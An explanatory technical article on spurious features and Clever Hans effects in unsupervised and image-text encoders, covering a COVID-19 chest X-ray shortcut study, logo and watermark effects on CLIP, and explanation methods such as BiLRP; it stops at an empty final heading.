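# Spurious features in unsupervised representation learning: how text, logos and noise come to organise data

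## Learning representations without labels, and what counts as a spurious grouping

In unsupervised representation learning, a machine learning model receives a large collection of images, texts or other data, with no labels for any particular task, and learns to turn each item into a list of numbers. Items the model treats as alike get lists that are close together. People use the lists to search an archive, sort it into groups, pick out odd items, or as input to a classifier that has only a few labelled examples to learn from. The approach has spread because labels are scarce and expensive, while raw data are plentiful.

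A model trained without labels may place two chest X-rays close together because both patients have the same disease, or because both images carry the same kind of printed annotation. In this setting, a spurious feature is a property, like the annotation, that draws items together although it has nothing to do with the grouping the user wanted.

### Encoders, representations and similarity

The encoder is the network that turns an input into a long list of numbers, called the representation or embedding. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), for example, used ResNet-50, a standard image network that gives 2,048 numbers per picture. How two lists compare matters more than any single number, which need not stand for anything a person could name.

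Two representations are usually compared by their dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers, or vectors, entry by entry and adds up the results. If Φ(x) is the representation of an input x, the similarity of x and x′ is ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions matter, and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Because a dot product is a sum, it can be broken down to find which parts of two images contributed most to it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used this property in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* to find out why several well-known encoders treat two images as similar.

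A downstream task is any task, such as classification, that uses an encoder after its training has finished. Two simple tests help show what information the encoder provides for such tasks. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations; its accuracy shows what a weighted sum of their entries can recover. A nearest-neighbour test finds the items closest to a given item and checks which labels they share. The same encoder can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

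### How training without task labels works

Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a training task built from the data themselves. SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes two altered copies of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Each kind of change is called an augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view. Training pulls the representations of two views of the same image together and pushes them away from those of all the other images in the batch, which makes the method contrastive. In a batch of 8,192 images, training contrasts each matched pair with 16,382 views of other images.

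The encoder can use any property that survives the augmentations and differs from photograph to photograph, whether or not it relates to objects. Crops of one photograph tend to share its range of colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops may match colours and learn little of general use, so they also distorted the colours. Increasing the strength of the distortion from one-eighth to full raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 59.6% to 63.2%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%. Training without labels therefore still depends on human judgement, because whoever picks the augmentations decides which differences the encoder should ignore.

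Barlow Twins, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, introduced, also starts from two distorted views of each image but has no unmatched pairs. Over a batch, it correlates every output of the network for one set of views with every output for the other set. The result is a square matrix C, and training minimises

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term pushes the diagonal towards 1, so that each output takes similar values under both distortions. The right-hand term pushes everything off the diagonal towards 0, so that no two outputs repeat each other. Methods of this family need some such safeguard, because an encoder that gave every image the same list would match all the views perfectly and be useless.

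CLIP learns from images paired with text. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. A batch of N images and N texts has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Encoders of this type are called image-text models.

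A caption is a kind of supervision, because a person wrote it, often about what the picture shows. It carries far more information than the fact that two crops come from the same photograph. Radford and colleagues call it natural language supervision, and they note that four earlier teams each used a different term for similar methods: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Image-text models are unsupervised only in that they are trained without labels for the eventual task. Kauffmann and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised in this sense, which is reasonable as long as one remembers that its training signal comes from captions. If an image-text model responds strongly to lettering, the captions may be the reason.

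Clustering, which is older than any of these methods, divides data into groups. In k-means, the best-known algorithm, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The distances can be computed from raw pixels, word counts or the output of a trained encoder, and the features that contribute most to them will have the most influence on the groups. Clustering can also be used to train an encoder. Zbontar and colleagues describe the idea as computing a target from one distorted view of an image and training the network to predict it from another view. DeepCluster gets its targets from k-means.

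Distance-based anomaly detection starts with a set of normal items, such as photographs of flawless bottles, and scores a new item by how far it lies from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple version, D2Neighbors, which compares raw pixels and takes a soft minimum of the distances, a kind of average in which the closest training images count most. They also studied PatchCore, which passes images through a trained network, compares them patch by patch, and gives each image the score of its most unusual patch. The operator sets a threshold above which an item counts as defective. Since the training set contains no defects, the detector has no example of a scratch or a dent and can score an item only by its distance from normal ones.

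### A feature is spurious only for some purpose

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as an association between an item's class label and an attribute that does not predict that label. This definition cannot be applied without labels. An encoder trained without labels that groups X-rays by hospital has made no mistake under its training objective, and may have done very well on it.

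Without labels, the standard for judging a grouping has to come from the user. Grouping chest scans by hospital is an error for a doctor who wants to find patients with similar lungs, but it is correct for an engineer tracing a fault in one hospital's scanner, for whom the patients' diseases are a distraction. The intended structure is the grouping the user wants the representation to follow, and a nuisance feature is a property of the input that is irrelevant to that structure. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a nuisance feature instead of the intended structure.

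Labels do not fully settle which correlations count as spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why each called a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal account. The more common reasons were that the correlation would fail on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was one a human would not use (53). A paper could give more than one reason. A correlation can also be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. For example, the tidal range predicts how bright the nights are because both follow the moon. Tides do not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is still useful for prediction.

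Bell and Wang's best example is an ImageNet picture of a person holding up a fish called a tench. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for "angler" or "person", so within that task only the pixels of the fish are relevant and the person is background. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intended.

Purposes vary, but once someone has stated one, whether a representation serves it is an empirical question, and the answer may be unwelcome. This variation causes more trouble for general-purpose encoders, because their makers cannot foresee every use. An encoder that responds mainly to people will suit someone sorting holiday photographs but fail someone sorting pictures of fish.

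### Contained, organising, harmful

Discussions of spurious features often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the representation contains the nuisance feature, so that a linear probe can recover, say, which hospital took an X-ray. The second is that the feature organises the representation, so that X-rays from one hospital are each other's nearest neighbours regardless of the patients' diagnoses. The third is that the feature is harmful because it causes errors on a downstream task.

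A representation can contain a feature without being organised by it. Suppose a representation has just two entries, +1 or −1 for ill or healthy, and +0.1 or −0.1 for hospital A or hospital B. A probe can recover the hospital perfectly. But two ill patients from different hospitals have a dot product of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while an ill and a healthy patient from the same hospital have −1 + 0.01 = −0.99, so each patient's nearest neighbours share their diagnosis. If the hospital entry is enlarged to ±3, the first dot product falls to 1 − 9 = −8 and the second rises to −1 + 9 = 8. The hospital now organises the representation, and a search for similar patients would return people from the same hospital. A linear probe trained on a fair mixture of patients can still read the diagnosis from its own entry without error.

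Whether the hospital entry harms a classifier depends heavily on the classifier's training data. If almost all the ill patients in it came from hospital A, the classifier may rely on the hospital entry and then miss ill patients from B. This could happen even with the faint ±0.1 version, particularly if the diagnosis entry were noisy, because a classifier can give a small entry a large weight. A feature can therefore organise a representation without harming a given task, or the reverse, but it must be contained in the representation to do either.

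The toy case leaves out the possibility that the diagnosis entry is missing. Feature suppression occurs when learning one feature causes a model to learn another feature in the data poorly or not at all. A downstream classifier can reweight the features the encoder kept, but it cannot recover any that were discarded.

### Clever Hans and the held-out test

Success by the wrong route is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people examined the horse in 1904 and found no trickery, and von Osten was indeed sincere.

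In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that revealed how the horse Hans got his answers. When the questioner knew the answer, 90 to 100% of Hans's responses were correct, compared with at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% in the 35 where he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the tapping reached the right number.

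In an earlier series with smaller blinders, there were 39 trials out of 108 in which nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked around the edge, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. Pfungst remarks that this count would have led to the conclusion that Hans needed no visual signs at all. A test that only partly removes a cue can therefore make the cue seem unnecessary.

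In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct output reached through a nuisance feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the term as another name for reliance on shortcuts. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner, and the classifier relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the classifier's response to the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

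Test accuracy didn't reveal this because people usually make a test set by shuffling one collection and holding part of it back, so the held-back pictures carry the same tags on the same classes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a minimal example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to use location rather than shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all pass a test on the original layout, so telling them apart requires images in which these features no longer go together.

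An unsupervised model may also correctly represent two images of the same class as similar, but do so because they share a logo or caption. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that common checks such as cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test over several splits of the same data, do not catch this flaw, and that it may surface only after deployment, when the data change. By then it may affect many downstream models, since they can all use the same encoder. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account of the work from the researchers' own institute in Berlin, describes such encoders as "a single point of failure". The people who build on these encoders seldom chose the training data. A medical team that fits a small classifier to a public encoder will normally test it on images held back from its own collection,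 which carry the same printed annotations as its training images.

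## Chest X-rays matched by their printed annotations

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, chest X-rays of patients with the disease were scarce, while those of other patients were plentiful, so many teams training models to detect it merged a large older collection with a small new one. Kauffmann and colleagues recreated that situation to test whether an encoder trained without diagnostic labels could pass a shortcut on to a classifier. The figures discussed here come from their 2024 preprint. They later reported the experiment in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

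### Two collections and one encoder

The older collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contributed 2,597 X-rays. A single hospital had gathered them between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19 existed, so all of them count as negative. The newer collection, which is public and hosted on GitHub, contributed 342 positive and 193 negative images. Cohen, Morrison and Dao started the GitHub collection with 123 frontal X-rays from websites and publications (*COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, 2020). They meant it to cover pneumonia more broadly, including cases of SARS, MERS and acute respiratory distress syndrome.

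Kauffmann and colleagues divided the patients 80:20 into a training set and a test set, so that no patient appeared in both.

| | NIH negatives | GitHub negatives | GitHub positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,552 | 168 | 272 |
| Test | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Every positive image came from GitHub, and 94% of the negatives in the training set came from NIH. A classifier could therefore label most of the training images correctly by detecting which collection each one came from.

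The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021) made it for systems that answer questions about medical images, and describe it in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*. They continued CLIP's training on more than 80,000 radiology images and their captions, taken from medical journal articles. The images covered the body from head to foot and included ultrasound, MRI, PET and mammography as well as X-rays, although the preprint's main text describes them as X-ray scans. The collection dates from 2018, so PubMedCLIP's medical training included no cases of COVID-19.

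Kauffmann and colleagues left the encoder frozen and trained a linear support vector machine on its representations. This classifier is fitted to leave as wide a margin as possible between two classes. It computes f(x) = w·Φ(x) + θ, with w and θ learned from the training set, and predicts COVID-19 when the result is above zero. Because the training set had ten negatives for every positive, they weighted the classes to count equally.

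### Ten false positives among 25 images

The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive images and on negative images, was 88.6% on the test set. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy by this measure fell to 75.2%. The false positive rate, the share of negative images classified as positive, was 14% overall and 40% on the GitHub images.

These rates are based on few images. The classifier got all 45 NIH images right but wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives as positive, giving a false positive rate of 40% for GitHub and 14% for all 70 images. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, gives 95% intervals of about 23% to 59% for the GitHub rate and 0% to about 8% for the NIH rate. The GitHub rate is therefore imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two collections.

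The fall from 88.6% to 75.2% is not separate evidence of a problem, because all the positives came from GitHub and leaving out the NIH images only removes 45 easy negatives. The overall figures imply that the classifier found 64 of the 70 positives, which would give 75.7% on GitHub, half a point above the reported value.

A rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would score 82.1% on this test set without using any medical information. The classifier scored higher, and it partly separated positive from negative images within the GitHub collection: it labelled 64 of the 70 positive images and 10 of the 25 negative ones as positive. Still, much of its overall score could have come from recognising which collection each image came from.

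The weakness would have been even harder to see with a more ordinary test set. If NIH had supplied 94% of the test negatives, as it did in training, the same error rates would have produced a false positive rate of about 2.5% and a balanced accuracy of about 94.5%. Kauffmann and colleagues consider a 40% false positive rate on varied images too high for any diagnostic use, and they warn that someone who didn't know the images' sources could easily have missed it.

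### Tracing one output back to the pixels

To find out which parts of an X-ray PubMedCLIP responded to, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a way to divide one output of a network among the pixels of its input. The calculation starts at the output, whose relevance is its own value, and works back layer by layer. When the network processes an image, neuron i contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to neuron k in the next layer, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection. In its basic form, LRP divides the relevance Rₖ of neuron k in the same proportions:

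Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 12 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, which add up to 6. These contributions are doubled to match the neuron's relevance, so the inputs receive 8, 6 and −2. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share of relevance from each. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output. Drawn over the image, the scores form a heatmap in which positive values mark pixels that raised the output and negative values mark pixels that lowered it.

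Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing a model's output among its inputs add up to the correct total, and that some of them are meaningless. Take a linear classifier whose output of 2 is the sum of +5 from one input and −3 from another. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring the signs, gives 1.25 and 0.75. These add up to 2, but the second input gets a positive share even though it lowered the output. The value of a heatmap therefore depends on the rule used at each layer, and that rule needs testing.

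### From one output to the similarity of two images

A similarity score depends on two images, so a heatmap of one cannot show which parts of the two images matched. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which extends LRP to pairs of images. BiLRP splits the dot product Σₘ Φₘ(x)Φₘ(x′) term by term.

For each entry m, BiLRP runs LRP on both images. This gives two relevance maps, one for where the entry's value came from in the first image and one for the second. It then multiplies every location in the first map by every location in the second, and adds up the products over all the entries:

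BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(Φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(Φₘ, x′)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all these pairwise products. Each number in the final table corresponds to a pair of places, one in each image.

In a simplified example, a representation has two entries. The first comes entirely from a printed label and the second entirely from the lungs. The entries are 3 and 1 for X-ray A, and 2 and 1 for X-ray B, so the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. BiLRP assigns 6 of this to the link between the two labels, 1 to the link between the two pairs of lungs, and 0 to the links between label and lungs. The labels account for six-sevenths of the similarity, even though both patients may have the same disease.

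An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so there are some 2.5 billion pixel pairs between two such images. Kauffmann and colleagues added up the pairs' contributions to the similarity into links between patches, drew the links as lines and left out those close to zero. A strong line means that the two patches together did much to raise the similarity. Many faint links across the lungs could also add up to a large contribution, but the drawing would not show them.

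Eberle and colleagues proved that the links add up exactly to the similarity score for a common type of network without bias terms (constants added at each neuron). Trained networks usually have bias terms, so in practice the total is approximate. To test BiLRP on a problem with a known answer, the team also trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matches more accurately than three simpler methods.

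In a second test, closer to practical use, Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to photographs of faces processed by VGG-16, an older image classifier. In its last layer before classification, the links rested on little more than the eyes or nose, while in a middle layer they covered more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. They confirmed this by training classifiers on each layer to identify 605 people. Accuracy was 62% with the middle layer but only 19% with the last. Neither test involved X-rays or an image-text model, so they support the method in general but give little evidence of how exact it is for PubMedCLIP.

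The 2025 survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* describes the approach as essentially a linear approximation of the network's computations around a reference input. Such an approximation can account for the score a pair of images received, but it may not predict the score after someone paints over a label, because the rest of the network can respond differently to the altered image.

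### Links between printed annotations

For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the strongest links joined text-like annotations that appeared on both images, so the similarity came from the print rather than the disease. BiLRP revealed this without information about which collection an image came from. Other pairs in the preprint's Supplementary Note A, each from the same class and the same collection, gave similar results. The annotations on the NIH images were much more uniform in type and position than those on the GitHub images.

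These pairs are good evidence that PubMedCLIP responds to printed marks on X-rays. They are weaker evidence of how much the marks matter across the collection, because the pairs were selected and the preprint gives no average share of similarity due to annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the response to the task of matching images with captions, for which lettering is often useful. PubMedCLIP may have kept the response from CLIP or learned it from the radiology captions, and the experiment does not show which.

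In Supplementary Note A, Kauffmann and colleagues also mapped the whole collection using t-SNE, a method that arranges representations on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. They coloured each X-ray by source and diagnosis, and the clusters followed the source more than the diagnosis. The positive images gathered in certain areas but overlapped heavily with the GitHub negatives. An image's source therefore helps to organise this representation, although the map alone cannot show that annotations are the reason.

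### From matched annotations to false positives

Similarity between images matters to the classifier because a support vector machine can also be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

The weights αᵢ are positive or zero for COVID-positive training images and negative or zero for the others. A new X-ray that resembles the positives more than the negatives gets a high score. But if a printed label makes the X-ray more similar to both groups by the same amount, the effect cancels out. Annotations can cause false positives only if they differ between the classes in the training set, and links between pairs of positives cannot show whether they do.

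Supplementary Note A fills part of this gap by applying LRP to the classifier's own output. The classifier used annotations as evidence both for and against COVID-19, and they supported its positive predictions most strongly. The annotations that counted against COVID-19 were consistently in the upper right corner. Most of the negative training images came from the NIH, and the annotations on the GitHub negatives did not coincide with those on the NIH images. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the GitHub negatives therefore lacked the evidence that would have favoured a negative prediction, and were often classified as positive.

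The main text gives a slightly different explanation for the errors, which is that reliance on text makes the GitHub positives and negatives hard to tell apart. Both explanations could be true. In the supplementary one, an annotation mainly indicates which collection an image belongs to, and other features can indicate this too. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports disk-shaped markers on the COVID-19 images from one source within COVIDx, another merged collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the classes in COVIDx also differ in sharpness and contrast, but found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If the GitHub and NIH images differ in similar ways, many of the false positives might remain even after every printed mark is erased.

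Merging datasets also causes problems for models that don't use an unsupervised encoder. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that deep learning systems for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. They describe merging datasets for training as a nearly ideal setting for learning shortcuts. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) describes an early study in which a model had learned to distinguish the datasets instead of the disease.

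This makes the X-ray experiment weaker evidence for one of the preprint's broader claims, that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning come more from the learning method than from the data. Any method could have used the shortcut in this data. The preprint reports no X-ray results for a second encoder or for a network trained with labels, so readers cannot tell how many of the ten errors were due to PubMedCLIP.

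Differences between the patients may explain some of the errors. The GitHub collection was created to gather pneumonia cases, so many of its negatives probably show seriously diseased lungs, whereas the NIH collection includes normal chests. Even a classifier that relied only on the lungs could mistake other kinds of pneumonia for COVID-19 more often than healthy chests. Kauffmann and colleagues do not separate the negatives by disease, so the size of this effect is unknown.

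An annotation may carry some medical information. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes another COVID-19 classifier that relied heavily on the printed "R" that marks a patient's right side. One suggested reason is that hospitals hit hard by the disease used machines that add the letter automatically. Another is that patients with COVID-19 often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the marker on the detector. If the second explanation is right, the letter is related to how ill the patient is, but a classifier that used it would still fail in a hospital with different practices.

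Covering the annotations and recounting the false positives would test the annotations' role directly, and adding an NIH-style mark to the GitHub negatives would test the explanation in Supplementary Note A. The preprint reports neither test for the X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues did add a logo to every picture in a set of truck photographs, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP.

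## Logos, watermarks and written words in image-text models

The chest X-ray experiment used a single encoder. In a second experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues compared four encoders with the same architecture (ResNet-50) on one task, using photographs of trucks. A printed logo misled the encoder that had learned from captions but had almost no effect on the other three.

### A logo on the garbage trucks

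Some photographs in ImageNet's garbage truck class carry a logo with lettering in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to trace why CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins treated two of these photographs as similar. In CLIP, the similarity came from the logos, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the trucks.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's representations to tell the eight classes apart. They tested each classifier on 400 photographs, 50 from each class, and again after adding a similar logo to every photograph. For comparison, they included a network trained with ImageNet's labels.

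| Encoder | Original photographs | With a logo on each |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The photographs were otherwise identical, so the logo must account for CLIP's fall of 4.5 points, or 18 images. The type of error is further evidence of the logo's effect. CLIP's classifier misclassified 78 of the logo images, labelling 43 of them (55.1%) "garbage truck". For the other encoders, that share was below 15%. The effect is still modest. According to the preprint's supplement, CLIP performed worst on the logo images, but the preprint's table puts it slightly ahead of Barlow Twins and well ahead of SimCLR.

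On a t-SNE map of the photographs and their copies with the logo added, CLIP's representations formed separate clusters with and without the logo. The logo had no such effect on the maps of the other three encoders. It therefore helps to organise CLIP's representation, but that alone does not make the classifier label a fire engine as a garbage truck. The classifier learned to associate the logo with garbage trucks from labelled training photographs, and CLIP made the logo prominent enough to be useful for classification. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work had found a network trained with labels that also relied on logos for the same class.

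SimCLR and Barlow Twins probably ignored the logo because it was in the corner. Both train by matching random crops of the same image, and these often leave out the corner, so a mark there seldom helps. CLIP matches whole images with captions, so a mark in the corner can still help.

### Captions that repeat the printed words

If a web page shows a book cover and the caption gives the book's title, an encoder that can read the cover can match the two without learning what a book looks like. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how common such captions are in LAION-2B, the training data for OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. LAION-2B contains about two billion image-text pairs from the web.

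One study used text-recognition software to compare the words in images with the words in their captions. It found text in 54.6% of the images. A third of all images, or 61% of those with text, shared at least one word with their caption. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as over 90%, but the paper's own counts do not support that. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30.5% with a looser match that allows for misread letters.

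LAION's filtering may have raised these figures. Its makers discarded every image-caption pair that scored below 0.28 for similarity on OpenAI's CLIP, and images with text tend to score well. To see how much the text itself contributed, Lin and colleagues painted over it. The average score of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when they covered the text, but only to 0.326 when they instead covered the places where other images had text. Some images scored higher with their text covered, evidently because it had interfered with matching them to their captions.

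CC12M, a smaller web collection, was filtered with rules rather than CLIP, so it offers a partial check. In CC12M, 37.1% of images contained text, and only 6.2% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture. This fits the idea that filtering with CLIP favours captions that repeat printed words, though the two collections may differ in other ways.

Training new models provides better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained versions of CLIP from scratch, each on three million image-caption pairs, and measured their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled pictures. The text encoder turns each class name into a representation, and the model assigns an image to the class whose representation is closest to the image's own. A ResNet-50 trained on randomly chosen pairs reached 20.4% accuracy. When every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of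 it, accuracy was 19.3%. When at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in its image, accuracy fell to 3.1%.

Text in the images did little harm by itself, and most of the damage came with captions that repeated it. Models trained on such pairs became good at matching written words but learned little about objects. Captions that mostly repeat text from the image also tend to be shorter and may carry less information, which could explain part of the collapse.

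Captions that repeat the text in their images could plausibly explain why the original CLIP responds to text, but Lin and colleagues did not analyse the 400 million pairs that OpenAI used. They compared the trained models on pictures of single words against a blank background. The average similarity between a picture and its word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, as one would expect if training on LAION-2B produces a stronger response to text.

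### The watermark on the cartons

Networks trained without captions can also rely on printed text if it is closely associated with one class. Photographs in ImageNet's carton class often have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and often a web domain or time stamp in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a VGG-16 network trained with labels used the Chinese watermark to recognise cartons, a finding it credits to earlier work.

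In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models on ImageNet-W, a watermarked version of ImageNet. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet to 49.4% on ImageNet-W. CLIP's accuracy on the trucks fell far less, but the two tests are not directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the marks are different.

In the carton case, the data were enough to produce the shortcut in a network trained with labels. This is evidence against treating Kauffmann and colleagues' claim that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data as a general rule. Training on captions also makes image-text models more likely to respond to print, which may be why the garbage truck logo affected only CLIP.

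### An automated search for misleading logos

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues point out in *SLANT* (2024) that Li and colleagues found the carton watermark by hand. The SLANT toolkit automates most of the search. To collect logos, Qraitem and colleagues used a CLIP model to score CC12M images against descriptions of logos and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 images. A manual check of 200 of these suggested that 2% of the collection were not logos.

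The user picks a target class T, such as "traffic light", and a set D of test pictures. SLANT pastes each logo a into the top left corner of every picture x and measures how often the model M then predicts the target:

S(a) = (1/|D|) Σₓ P(M(x with a) = T)

A person looks through the 50 highest-scoring logos and removes any that depict the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light. This took less than two minutes per target because logos are visible, unlike the camera and compression traces that some encoders pick up.

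Qraitem and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, with four ImageNet classes as targets: traffic light, parachute, iPod and starfish. The search repeatedly returned the Apple logo for the iPod, and logos in traffic-light colours for the traffic light. Adding one to four of the selected logos to each picture lowered overall accuracy. It also lowered precision for the target class (for example, the share of pictures labelled "traffic light" that showed traffic lights), in some cases almost to zero. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values.

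Logos drawn at random from the collection had little effect, so most logos are probably harmless for a given class. The search selects the most harmful of 87,000 candidates, so it does not estimate how often logos in everyday pictures cause errors.

All four tests were zero-shot, so CLIP did not learn to connect the Apple logo with iPods from labelled photographs. It must have learned the link in its own training, whereas the truck classifier learned its link between logo and class from ImageNet. CLIP's link is reasonable because iPods carry the Apple logo, but it becomes spurious when the logo appears on a picture of something else.

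The effect of logos can carry over to larger systems that use CLIP. Some logos made CLIP more likely to match photographs of faces with unflattering adjectives. The same logos changed the answers of LLaVA, a language model that processes images through a CLIP encoder. Qraitem and colleagues also found that logos can change the outcome of automated content moderation.

### Components that respond to print

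SLANT can only find logos, because logos are all it tries. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched CLIP for misleading features without choosing the kind of feature in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal representation x as a sum of a few components:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, aᵢ is the strength of that component in the image, b is a constant, and ε is the part the sum does not capture. At most 64 of the 30,000 components are active for any image. Researchers interpret a component by looking at the images that activate it most. In one CLIP model, Dreyer and colleagues found components that responded to watermarks, printed captions and car logos.

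Dreyer and colleagues then estimated how much each component contributes to the match between a picture and a class name. If y is the cosine similarity of the two, the relevance of component j is approximately aⱼ ∂y/∂aⱼ, an estimate of how far y would fall without it. They used pictures that belong to the class to establish a normal range of relevance for each component. They then looked for pictures from other classes that also scored highly for the class name, and flagged any component whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above normal. If "crane" is meant as the bird, for example, a component that responds to construction machinery would stand out. They reviewed the flagged components by hand.

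The search produced 232 failure cases. Two-thirds came from ambiguous class names: 76 involved words with several meanings and 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". Another 57 were spurious visual correlations, and 21 (about 9%) involved text in the picture. These are counts of distinct failures, not of affected pictures, so the most common kind may not cause the most errors in use.

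Dreyer and colleagues used the cases to test several vision transformers, a type of network that cuts an image into small square patches. Larger models were better at separating true members of a class from the misleading pictures, but they still made such errors. The test may make the larger models look better than they are because, apart from 50 known artefacts taken from earlier work, the cases came from one of the smaller models. Pictures that only a larger model would get wrong are therefore missing. The largest model also had different training data, so it is hard to attribute its performance to size alone.

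Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations handled written words and ambiguous terms better than classification by class name did, but they handled spurious correlations worse. They do not use names, so they cannot confuse two meanings of "crane", but they can learn from labelled pictures to associate a logo with "garbage truck".

Longer class descriptions, placed in a sentence such as "an image of a ...", also made written words less misleading. They raised the probability that a true class member outscored a misleading picture by 0.117, with a standard error of 0.033. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short printed word has less influence when the description is longer. Longer descriptions did not help with spurious correlations, where the change was −0.005.

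### Newer encoders

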